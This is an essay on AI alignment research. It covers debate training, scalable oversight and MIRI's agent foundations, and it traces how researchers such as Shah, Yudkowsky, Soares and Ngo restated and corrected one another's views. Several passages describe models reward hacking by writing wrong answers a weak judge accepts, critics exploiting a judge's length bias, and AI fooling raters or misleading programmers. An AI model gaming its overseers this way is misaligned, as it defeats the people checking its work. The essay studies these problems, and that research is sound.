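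All of these experiments tested judges on finished debates. Christiano's plan also required training, in which an AI has time to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as judge. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, but the judge stayed accurate for much longer when training included a critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the trainers checked its answers against the correct ones.

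This is the best evidence so far that debate can help in training, but Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the theoretical problem that a judge's ability to certify right answers doesn't guarantee that training will teach a model to find them. With enough rounds of debate, a judge of limited ability could in principle certify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

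Repeated oversight still looks fragile. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) modelled a process close to Christiano's induction, in which trusted AI systems oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted overseers for the next step. Engels estimated that with an overall gap of 400 Elo points in general ability (a chess player with that advantage would expect to score about 91%), the process would succeed 51.7% of the time using debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time using three other kinds of oversight. All four estimates were lower for stronger systems.

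An outsider restating the case today would have to explain what has replaced Christiano's strong overseer. Kenton and colleagues, including Shah, use a judge weaker than the model it trains. They expect debate to keep working because the critic is the same model it criticises, so the two improve together. The outsider would also have to say that the judge must be able to check the critic's claims, and that proponents still need a way to stop either side from exploiting the judge. The restatement should not suggest that success in mathematics has carried over to tasks without clear answers, such as open-ended research, or that anyone has solved the problem of human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no literature on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that AI researchers would produce.

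The restatement should also include any slowdown the plan causes, since Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown would be almost fatal. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable and used only half of each batch to improve the model's solutions, so the model took longer to reach its best performance. They argue that this delay matters less than it seems, because developers who trained without a critic and had no correct answers to check against would not know when to stop.

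## A funder and an outsider restate the case for agent foundations, 2017–2020

Outsiders have struggled to restate the case for agent foundations, partly because its proponents don't all support the research for the same reasons. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, published a short version of MIRI's case in 2017. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted its core but corrected several points. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant a few months later, mainly because an outside expert had praised one of MIRI's mathematical results. In 2020 Issa Rice, trying to understand what the public debate over agent foundations was about, described three possible cases for it, and supporters of the research disagreed about which was right.

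### Uncertainty about mathematics

MIRI called its core research in this area "highly reliable agent design". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as an agent architecture that reliably pursues a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never envisioned. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) lists four topics: how an AI should learn about a world that contains it, how it should decide when others can predict or copy it, how it can trust agents more powerful than itself without simulating them, and how it should handle logical uncertainty.

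Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but would take too long to work out, such as whether a particular 300-digit number is prime. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime, and ln 10³⁰⁰ is about 691, so a reasonable first estimate of the chance is 1 in 691. If the number ends in 7, it isn't divisible by 2 or 5, which raises the chance by a factor of 2 × 5/4, to about 1 in 276. If its digits also show that it isn't divisible by 3, the chance rises by another factor of 3/2, to about 1 in 184.

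The reasoner has only done more arithmetic and has learned nothing about the outside world. Standard probability theory doesn't allow these intermediate answers, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them. The probability should therefore have been 0 or 1 from the start.

MIRI's best-known result on this problem, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market prices every statement of the form "the *n*th digit of pi is 7" at 20 cents, including digits too distant for traders to calculate in time. A trader could sell one share for each digit. About one share in ten would pay out, so the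 trader would make 10 cents a share on average, forever. To prevent this, the prices must approach 10 cents. MIRI's researchers proved that a computer could produce such prices, though their method is far too slow to use.

Soares told Dewey that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons realistically about the physical world must handle it. MIRI expected that understanding how an AI does this would help keep the AI working on what its operators intended, and was not trying to prevent one particular disaster. Dewey suggested that AlphaGo already handled something like logical uncertainty when it estimated the result of searching more Go positions than it had time to examine.

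### Dewey's version and Soares's corrections

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed cases for MIRI's research. None seemed to capture MIRI's views very well, and Dewey and other staff did not find them persuasive, so he fell back on a simpler argument. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Developers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes in designing one. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so developers should understand what they are doing before they build it.

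Dewey added that the argument didn't depend on any specific way AI might fail. He thought the main benefit would be protection against problems nobody had foreseen, and compared the research to basic science such as Faraday's and Maxwell's work on electromagnetism.

Soares called the steps about mistakes "a decent summary of why we prioritize HRAD research", but he reworded the claim that minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. He meant that some early design choices look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This choice still causes security holes.

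Soares did not think that advanced AI had to be free of bugs, or that most serious flaws would end in catastrophe. He expected that a team that cared about safety would most likely fail because it couldn't build advanced AI at all, or because it could see that its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in time. Dewey said this was particularly helpful. Without this correction, a critic could easily have attacked MIRI for believing that one ordinary bug would destroy the world.

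Soares also wanted less emphasis on unforeseen problems, because MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it thought were easy to foresee. This confused Dewey, who had understood that MIRI didn't choose its research by thinking about failures. He pointed out that Soares's own example of logical uncertainty seemed to confirm this. Soares explained that MIRI did expect certain kinds of failure, such as an AI's goal matching the intended one while the AI was weak and diverging from it later, or the AI having a reason to mislead its programmers. But MIRI hoped that a better general understanding would help with many of these failures at once, and it did not assign one research problem to each.

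Dewey was therefore right that the research problems did not correspond to particular failures, but wrong about why. He learned this only because he asked a follow-up question after Soares had broadly approved his summary.

### Why Dewey stayed doubtful

Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that mature agent foundations research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% to allow for the other research they would do.

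One reason was that he could find no case where a complete set of axioms describing an AI system had helped anyone design or fix it. His main example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He also doubted that such theories would suit advanced AI if it resembled the machine learning of 2017.

Dewey thought it was more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He took this view largely from Christiano, including the argument that an AI needs only a rough understanding of people to avoid disaster. Dewey also expected that if developers were missing something fundamental, at least some of the resulting problems would show up in weaker systems, where researchers could notice them. MIRI's case is much weaker if developers will get useful warnings, but Dewey admitted that some failures might appear only in very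 capable systems.

Dewey's remaining reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and most saw little potential to reduce risk. Dewey thought it unlikely that this was only because MIRI had explained itself badly, since the reviewers' descriptions of the papers' questions, conclusions and purpose seemed accurate to him.

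This was effectively an informal ideological Turing test of the reviewers, but Dewey was the judge. He had found it hard to get clear reasons from MIRI himself, so he may not have noticed if the reviewers had misunderstood the same things. He also thought lack of support had been misleading in one case, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a very significant advance in philosophy.

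Readers also worried about Dewey's advisers. One noted that all four technical advisers on the 2016 grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured using it for alignment, and that two worked at OpenAI. Christiano, one of those two, had advised on MIRI's research while developing the alternative that Dewey preferred. Another reader replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and later moved away from it.

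Dewey also said he found it much easier to understand why Christiano thought his plan was promising than to understand anything beyond the basic case for MIRI's. That may have affected his comparison of the two agendas, since an argument can be easier to follow without being better. One reader suggested that Christiano's plan looked simpler only because fewer people had criticised it.

### What moved the money

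Dewey still supported funding MIRI despite his 10% estimate. Few others would pay for the research, and he thought there was more than a 1% chance that MIRI's views were closer to the truth than his. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

Open Philanthropy had already given MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) says it did so "despite strong reservations" about the research. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its advisers agreed that the work would probably not be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

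In October 2017, at least three months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of its annual budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two main reasons for the increase. First, a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Both the field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered this researcher outstanding, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Second, Open Philanthropy had made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

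Neither reason involved understanding MIRI's case better. Open Philanthropy still had reason to be sceptical from most of its advisers and most of the arguments it had considered, although it was now more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Dewey could have understood MIRI perfectly without having the evidence in the review. The review praised the quality of a mathematical result, which doesn't show that the result would help anyone build safe AI.

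Dewey's work may have helped indirectly. One of his main doubts had been the lack of strong support among AI researchers, so a strong supporter was the kind of evidence he had been missing. But Open Philanthropy didn't credit his post, and Nick Beckstead, not Dewey, investigated the grant.

Later increases are also hard to attribute to better understanding. Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2,652,500 over two years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), Open Philanthropy announced another $7,703,750, more than twice the 2017 grant, but said it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages much as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

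In *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, Ngo (2026) strongly criticises these decisions. He compares MIRI's 2017 grant with the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI that year (Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support*, 2017), and argues that Dewey deferred to researchers who did not yet take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. This criticism is fair when applied to Dewey's argument that unpopular research would attract fewer people to the field. But Dewey said he relied most on Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who he thought did understand the importance of alignment. One of Ngo's readers objected that MIRI had also made serious strategic mistakes, including a plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI.

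### Rice's three cases

In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux in the "realism about rationality" debate* (2020), Rice tried to identify the case for HRAD work that MIRI's researchers found most convincing. Rice was interested only in the claim that HRAD work was the most important technical work in alignment, not the weaker claim that more of it would be useful.

The first case is that researchers are badly confused about basic concepts, such as what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Reducing that confusion would help developers predict, explain and fix problems, even if nobody found exact equations for good reasoning.

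The second case requires an exact theory that lets developers build at least one AI from scratch and understand why it is safe. They could choose whatever design was easiest to understand and wouldn't have to use current machine learning.

The third case, the most ambitious, requires an exact theory that could predict how any agent would behave, including one that somebody else built by methods nobody fully understood. Rice compared the second case to "there exists" in logic and the third to "for all".

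A critic could therefore refute one case without refuting the others. In Rice's summary, the research is the top priority if safety work on machine learning is unpromising and at least one of the three cases succeeds. A critic who agrees that the machine learning work is unpromising would have to reject all three cases to deny that the research is the top priority.

Rice thought MIRI's researchers mainly held the first or second case, and quoted Soares, Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Demski in support, but the replies were less clear-cut.

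| Person replying | Less confusion | One agent built from an exact theory | Predicting any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Bensinger | Roughly right | Roughly right | Not achievable in time |
| John Wentworth | No opinion given | No opinion given | What he mainly works towards |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Close to her fallback plan | Close to her two preferred plans | Too ambitious |

Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote that mathematics would improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning and probably show that they had been using some of the wrong concepts. He added that he hadn't checked this with MIRI's researchers, who had different ideas about how the world was most likely to achieve aligned AI. He also thought it was hard for confused people to say what becoming less confused would look like.

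Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the third case was both true and enough to make this kind of research the highest priority, though he did not think it was the only possible justification.

Kosoy, a mathematician with her own theoretical agenda, rejected the third case because no general method can work out what arbitrary computer code will do. She wanted a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm with a proof, or at least solid evidence, that it met the definition. If that was impossible, she would accept a practical algorithm that resembled a slower one proven to meet the definition. Failing that, she would accept a theory that described every way an AI could fail, with informal arguments that a particular design avoided those failures. She thought a sane civilisation would wait for the first plan, but that in practice people should use the best plan available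 when competing projects became too dangerous to ignore.

Rohin Shah, one of the critics Rice had quoted, was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans than about MIRI's research, because her plans directly concerned the AI that people would eventually build. A critic may therefore need different objections for two people who both value mathematical theory.

### Realism about rationality

Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018, when he was sceptical of agent foundations. He used it for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is a useful idea, but no short formula can calculate an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. A realist about rationality expects to find a formula for good reasoning that is something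 like the one for momentum.

Rice's second and third cases seem to need a belief of this kind because they require exact theories, but the first doesn't. Demski, who worked at MIRI, wrote that he didn't think there was a "true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused. So proving Ngo right would not have changed Demski's mind about the research.

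Shah had an objection that also applied to the first case. He argued that people can build complicated things on a theory only if it is very exact. Programmers can add two numbers without thinking about the computer's circuits because the circuits almost always work as expected. An inexact theory can help with questions close to its subject, but its errors make it unreliable further away. Shah thought agent foundations was too far from real AI, because its ideas would have to apply first to machine learning and then to whatever advanced systems machine learning produced.

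David Manheim, who later helped Rice turn the post into a paper, disagreed with how Rice had used this idea. He argued that a theory is useful when people can estimate how wrong it is. Economists who assume that people are perfectly rational know the assumption is false, but they can partly estimate the error it introduces. A more realistic model of behaviour may be less useful if they can't tell how its errors will add up. This argument makes inexact theories look better than Shah suggested, but supporters of agent foundations would still have to show that they could estimate the errors in theirs.

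### Whose acceptance counts?

Rice hoped that proponents would state clearly which case they held, or say that they held several. Judging by the replies, "the case for agent foundations" may have no single correct restatement, since Wentworth could accept one that Bensinger and Kosoy would reject. A writer could avoid this by saying that the research might help in any of three ways, but that would describe the group without giving any proponent's own reasons.

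Dewey had partly dealt with this problem by attributing his version to MIRI, "or at least Nate and Eliezer" (Soares and Yudkowsky). Even so, he and Soares may have been discussing different cases. Dewey described the research as a search for complete axioms, and objected that such axioms had not helped with real AI. This is a good objection to Rice's second case, but Rice used one of Soares's replies to Dewey as evidence for the first case, which doesn't need complete axioms. Soares thought Dewey's objection was reasonable in general, but gave the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes as clearer examples of useful theory. He also wondered whether he and Dewey had misunderstood each other. Soares had approved Dewey's summary before they settled this.

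Whose approval matters depends on how someone plans to use the restatement. A funder like Dewey most needs the approval of the people who will spend the money, because their reasons determine what they work on. A researcher choosing an agenda should consider every serious case, since Wentworth's reasons could justify the work even if MIRI's did not. A critic can answer just one version, but should say whose it is. Ngo admitted that he had sometimes criticised claims that turned out not to be cruxes for the researchers. He thought this was partly because critics had to work out what the position was before they could argue against it.

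### The case in 2025 and 2026

MIRI is no longer the obvious judge of a restatement. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had become very pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year to work independently.

Other people continue the research. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes Dovetail as a group that uses foundational mathematics to understand the nature of AI agents. GreaterWrong's *Agent foundations* index includes Kosoy's October 2025 lectures on the theory of how machines learn and her April 2026 paper on predicting sequences.

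Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argued that the field differs from both ordinary science and ordinary mathematics. Scientists usually explain things they have observed, but the powerful agents Altair wants to understand don't exist yet. Unlike mathematicians, who can choose any axioms they like, he needs axioms that describe something real. He compared the field to the theory of computation, much of which people could work out without experiments once they had the idea of a computing machine. He found it hard even to think of an experiment that would be relevant to his work.

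A reader replied that Altair could test his ideas on people and on existing AI systems, both of which behave partly like agents. If a theory didn't apply to either, the reader saw no reason to trust it about more powerful AI. The reader also thought the theory of computation was an unusually successful example, and that people forget the many elegant theories that turned out to be useless. Another reader answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that abstract reasoning produced some of the most important ideas in science, including relativity and information theory. This is a good argument for starting without experiments, but a weaker one for continuing without them, particularly now that AI agents are easy to study.

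Ngo now argues more broadly that alignment research has to work on future systems far more capable than those available for testing. He says scientific theories such as Newton's have sometimes held far beyond the cases their authors studied, while improvements to current models offer no similar assurance. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims for this kind of theory. He accepts that people have come much closer to building advanced AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, as supporters of machine-learning approaches predicted. But he argues that this success doesn't show their approach to safety will work.

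One of Ngo's readers, who had contributed to an early agent foundations result, loved the field but thought it had little connection to aligning the AI now under development. Another doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, though he conceded that some subjects remain messy.

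*My research agenda in agent foundations* gives a more personal reason. Its author thinks one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI down, but works on theory because of an unusual talent for it. Someone who restated only Ngo's argument would miss this reason and might wrongly expect the author to recommend the field to everyone.

Ngo made the clearest change of agenda connected with this debate. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, but took it up about two years before his 2026 post. He has also said that he now holds a view very close to the realism about rationality that he described in 2018 in order to reject. He attributes taking up agent foundations to his conclusions about how alignment research had developed over the previous decade, and doesn't say that describing that view influenced him.

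## Rohin Shah and Nate Soares restate views they reject, 2021–2022

In November 2021 Rohin Shah asked Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo to check his draft summary of their debate about AI risk. Yudkowsky objected to four passages and Ngo to three. Shah changed nearly everything they asked him to, but his reasons for disagreeing with Yudkowsky stayed the same. In 2022 Nate Soares, who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, described the plans of more hopeful researchers and explained why he thought the plans would fail. Several of the researchers replied that he had got their work wrong. Careless reading explains some of these mistakes, but Shah, Ngo and Paul Christiano all knew the pessimists' arguments well and still could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares were so confident of disaster. This suggests that the two had not explained their confidence well.

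Ngo and Yudkowsky held their debate in September 2021 on Discord, a chat service, with Soares as moderator. MIRI published it almost unedited, along with later discussions among other researchers, as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. The last transcript, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), contains Shah's draft, the corrections and three further chats.

### The argument Shah had to summarise

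Yudkowsky expected that once AGI could reach dangerously superhuman levels, only a few groups would have it for somewhere between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have it and somebody would destroy the world. To prevent this, one of the first groups would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop everyone else. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. (He said he had a different act in mind that would be easier to do safely.)

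An AI that could do this would have to predict the consequences of its actions, notice obstacles and find ways around them. Yudkowsky argued that developers could not make these abilities work only for harmless purposes. In his analogy, developers who taught a system to drive red cars very well might get it to refuse to drive blue ones, but it would still be able to drive them. Similarly, an AI that could plan around every obstacle to building nanomachines could also plan around people who tried to stop it.

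Yudkowsky also doubted that training would give such an AI the goals its developers wanted. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but people went on to build Moon rockets without caring how many descendants this would give them. Their abilities carried over to new situations much better than their tendency to do what selection had favoured. People also make predictable mistakes when they rate an AI's behaviour, so an AI that learned exactly what earns high ratings would learn that fooling the raters earns them.

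### What Yudkowsky and Ngo corrected

| Shah's draft | Objection | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| This is Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had never called it that | "His argument in this dialogue" |
| Expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of an AI's plans | Yudkowsky did not divide up the problem this way, or rule out other solutions | Expect catastrophe "by default" |
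| Ngo thinks "narrow AI" might save the world | Ngo meant any AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency | Uses Ngo's description |
| People would carry out a narrow AI's plans to save the world, but not plans to destroy it | Ngo thought plenty of people would use narrow AI destructively | Omits the claim |
| Ngo thinks AI could aim at properties of its plans instead of outcomes in the world | Ngo meant that such properties would be the AI's primary aim | Uses Ngo's wording |
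| Yudkowsky finds it "plausible", but unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research better than people | Yudkowsky thought AI doing such powerful work would be dangerous however it worked | AI that helps enough to matter is "almost certainly already dangerous" |
| An AI that only states plans is a small improvement, and its plans can be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted their goal | Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement if the plans could save the world, and would never have used the clause about agents | Omits both claims |

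On the day Shah sent his draft, Yudkowsky added a preface to the transcript of his debate with Ngo, asking people not to call anything in it his main idea or key point. He chose his arguments to suit the person he was talking to, so he might spend most of a conversation on a point only because the other person doubted it. He suggested replacing "Eliezer's main reply is" with "Eliezer replied that", because readers can observe what he said but often guess wrong about what matters most to him.

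This is a sensible rule for quoting a debate, but a critic also needs to know how much Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on the argument. Shah asked whether it was one of several independent arguments, in which case refuting it would hardly affect that pessimism, or Yudkowsky's central argument with emphases chosen for Ngo. The published emails contain no answer, so Shah settled for the phrase "in this dialogue", and readers of his summary alone can't tell whether the argument was a crux.

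The phrase about constraining goals made Yudkowsky seem to recognise only one kind of solution. He had told Ngo that the first workable approach would mostly involve stopping an AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need. He later told Shah about ways to stop an AI searching as hard as it can for the best plan. Neither approach depends on giving the AI a better goal, and a critic who relied on the draft might have accused Yudkowsky of overlooking both. Shah asked whether he should also change an earlier sentence, which said that training "does not constrain the goals" of an AI's plans. Again there is no published answer, and Shah kept the sentence. The newsletter therefore still describes the problem partly in terms Yudkowsky had said were not his. But Shah thought the argument needed a step like this, and Yudkowsky had not supplied another.

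Shah had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky himself, who had written that Ngo's idea was "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". Shah realised that this meant only that it was likelier than other miracles. (A horse at 100 to 1 is a more plausible winner than one at 1,000 to 1.)

The rest of that sentence contained a more serious mistake. In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky doubted that narrow AI would ever be good enough at alignment research, which suggests that a narrow AI that was good enough would be safe. Yudkowsky replied that the work itself requires dangerous abilities, and that asking for a safely weak AI to do it was like asking for "nonwet water". Proving that simple AI could do alignment research would therefore have answered the objection in Shah's draft but not the one Yudkowsky made.

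Yudkowsky did hold the doubt that Shah's draft attributed to him, though. A week later he told Shah that models trained only on text would probably not learn to do engineering as well as a clever person before the world ended. (Progress in models that reason in writing has since made this look too pessimistic.) Yudkowsky held both opinions, but Shah had given the wrong one as Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo.

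Ngo's correction to "narrow AI" also changed the position a critic would have to refute. He included "oracles", general AI systems that only answer questions, and in the debate he had imagined an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than any human. A reader of the draft might have pictured something more like a chess program. When Yudkowsky called the position "just not plausible", Ngo asked whether he meant the position or Shah's summary of it. Yudkowsky said he meant the position, and that he wouldn't have presumed to judge the summary on Ngo's behalf.

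### Shah's disagreements before and after

The draft ended with Shah's own opinion. He strongly agreed that plans with a large impact require the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky feared and that people would build AI capable of it. He was more optimistic for three reasons:

- Imperfect safety methods could raise the level of intelligence at which AI causes extinction, perhaps far enough for people to carry out a pivotal act first. For example, if an AI only states its plans, a deadly plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice.
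- Powerful reasoning is dangerous only if it serves a bad goal, and an AI might acquire a good enough goal without much work on alignment.
- People would coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest projects.

All three appeared word for word in Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), published 11 weeks after the draft. Shah's opinion was the same except that he changed "narrow AI" to "non-scary AI" in a closing remark.

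The corrections gave Shah no obvious reason to revise his points about goals and coordination. They gave him more reason to revise his argument for imperfect methods, because he had cited Ngo's suggestions as examples and one of those now covered a much wider range of AI. In the corrected reply, Yudkowsky also directly denied that an AI could be both useful enough and safe enough. Shah didn't answer this in the newsletter, but he wrote that he wished more of the debate had been about it because it looked like a major crux.

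The check also missed a misunderstanding. Shah had written that "the plan itself" was risky, and Yudkowsky did not object to the phrase. But Shah thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan capable of building nanomachines would be dangerous, whoever made it, which seemed obviously false to Shah if the planner meant well. He asked whether Yudkowsky or Soares, if they were much cleverer, could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation while leaving the aliens in control. Both said they could, but wouldn't want to.

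Shah then understood that the danger depended on the planner's motives after all. Yudkowsky had meant that reading a plan would not protect people, because a hostile superintelligence would choose one that looked convincing but would kill them. The draft's sentence fit this meaning because it mentioned an AI pursuing the wrong goal, so Yudkowsky could accept the wording without discovering how Shah had interpreted it.

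### A passing answer

On 7 November Soares asked Shah to try an explicit ideological Turing test. Shah had been defending methods that let an AI learn what people want. Soares thought these amounted to telling the AI to pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He asked Shah to explain, from Soares's or Yudkowsky's point of view, what work would remain after that and why it was hard.

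Shah answered about 15 minutes later. He wrote that the main problem was getting an AI to care about CEV at all. Developers couldn't train an AI directly on CEV because nobody could compute it. Even if they could, the AI might learn a different goal that matched CEV during training but not in a new situation, such as building nanomachines. Nobody could check which goal it had learned by reading its internal numbers. Competitors would also be racing each other, most people wouldn't understand the danger, and there would be little time.

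Soares called this "Passable". As one example of what was missing, he gave the claim that an AI would tend to kill everyone on the first real attempt if its developers had made a mistake, but he didn't think Shah had been trying to list everything. Shah had warned that he was using his own terms because it was faster. Soares didn't object to that, and he judged the restatement more leniently than Yudkowsky had judged the newsletter.

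Shah had passed the test, but within half an hour he said that what confused him most was how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were in their view. He could usually agree that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem they named. But he couldn't see why failing to solve one meant almost certain death, since an AI might happen to learn the right goal anyway and many people would be trying to prevent disaster.

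Later that day Shah suggested that the crux might be a point Soares had mentioned in passing, whether people had to succeed on the first attempt. He readily agreed that they would get only one chance with a superintelligence they couldn't control, but not that experiments on weaker, controllable systems would teach them almost nothing about it. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. He gave the example of the researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI in a summer at Dartmouth in the 1950s. Their failure taught them that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

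### Soares describes other people's plans

Soares published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* in 2022. He assessed each plan against the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly start to work in many new situations but its good behaviour does not. He had described this in an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*. Much of the criticism consisted of imaginary conversations with the researchers, which Soares acknowledged was a weakness. One reader said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases when the researchers' own words were available to quote. Another praised Soares for engaging with other people's research more seriously than most of the field did.

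Soares had an imaginary Ngo and Shah say, "So I don't see why you're worried". Ngo replied that he was worried for the same reasons, and gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, but didn't see why Soares was so *confident*. This mistake was less excusable than most because Soares had been in the chat when Shah made the same distinction. Soares had even explained it to Yudkowsky, suggesting that optimists think it "not obvious" whether alignment will be hard.

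John Wentworth, whose research on abstractions is a form of agent foundations, was described as mostly working on an account of human values. He replied that the topic had come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky and that he had never spent much time on it. He was mainly studying how AI systems and brains represent abstract concepts.

Christiano's correction was more technical. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows. ELK involves training a "reporter" that answers questions using the model's internal state. Soares argued that the reporter would fail when the model's concepts became too alien for it to interpret, or would have to be so capable that it was dangerous itself. He compared this to following the evolution of mammals with brain scans and being surprised when one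 species suddenly developed much more advanced thought.

Christiano replied that ARC hoped to update the reporter after every small step of training, so it would only have to keep up with small changes, rather than decode an alien mind from outside as a separate AI would. Soares had also warned that a model might gain abilities by some route other than training, as humans did through culture. Christiano said that ARC often looked for such routes, and listed four. He thought some posed real problems but had found none that ruined the approach. He found the sharp left turn too vague to provide a specific example of an AI whose thinking would defeat the approach, and asked Soares for one.

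Another member of the ELK project made a different correction, saying that ARC did not expect to be able to ask a model whether it was deceiving people, because the model might not know. He said ARC accepted not understanding most of a model's thinking if it could get reliable answers to a narrow set of questions about the consequences of the model's actions. He also said that ELK was not meant to solve the sharp left turn, which belonged to a separate part of the alignment problem.

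This partly supports Soares's conclusion. He had described ELK inaccurately, but someone working on it agreed that it was not aimed at the problem he cared about most. Shah also agreed that the plans he considered mostly ignored the sharp left turn, but said this was because he thought it unlikely. Soares could be right that few people were working on the problem even though he had misdescribed their work. But he needed an accurate account of their reasons to know how to persuade them. Shah wanted evidence that a sharp left turn was likely, so another explanation of why current plans would fail after one would not persuade him. A better ELK reporter would not persuade Soares either, because it would not address his main concern.

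The same discussion also resolved a smaller misunderstanding. In an admittedly uncharitable summary, Wentworth said Christiano's method assumed that making a vague problem precise was never the hard part. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that people should be able to give examples of a difficulty and show how it defeats particular plans, not that they should formalise it. Wentworth thanked him and said he basically accepted this.

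### Misread or badly explained?

When a critic restates a view incorrectly, the critic is probably at fault if the proponent can point to an earlier passage that already states the view correctly. If several careful readers have trouble with the same point, the explanation is more likely to be at fault.

By this standard, Soares misread at least some of the researchers he criticised. Lukas Finnveden, who had written most of an appendix about alignment for a paper on truthful AI, denied that it offered truthfulness as a way to avoid the hard problems, and quoted a passage from the appendix saying that work on truthfulness would probably run into many of the same difficulties. Stuart Armstrong's case is less clear. Soares had described Armstrong's approach as getting an AI to ask people about ambiguous cases. Armstrong replied that this was a minor part he had repeatedly tried to play down,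 but he also apologised for having "again failed to communicate" what he was doing.

The optimists failed to understand why the pessimists were so confident, and the pessimists seem more responsible for that failure. Bergal reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that many optimistic researchers said they did not understand MIRI's views well, and that Shah was one of two who wanted to understand other people's views much better. Shah then tried to do so in three long chats. Even Christiano, who knew MIRI's thinking unusually well, found the central argument too vague to assess. Ngo said that Yudkowsky had a concept of goal-directed reasoning that other people lacked, so they couldn't tell what it predicted.

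Yudkowsky partly agreed. He told Ngo that he wasn't able to explain some of the ideas behind his view. Soares was also unsure about his own explanations. Shah had suggested that a 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility was an attempt to find out whether an AI could accept correction and still pursue a goal efficiently. Soares reworded this at length. When Shah tried again, Soares answered that MIRI had hoped to show that the apparent conflict between the two was superficial, and had failed. Shah said this sounded like his original suggestion. Soares replied that Shah's wording felt "foreign", but that he couldn't tell whether it left out a distinction he had never managed to communicate. An acceptance test gives no clear result when the judge doesn't know whether a difference in wording matters.

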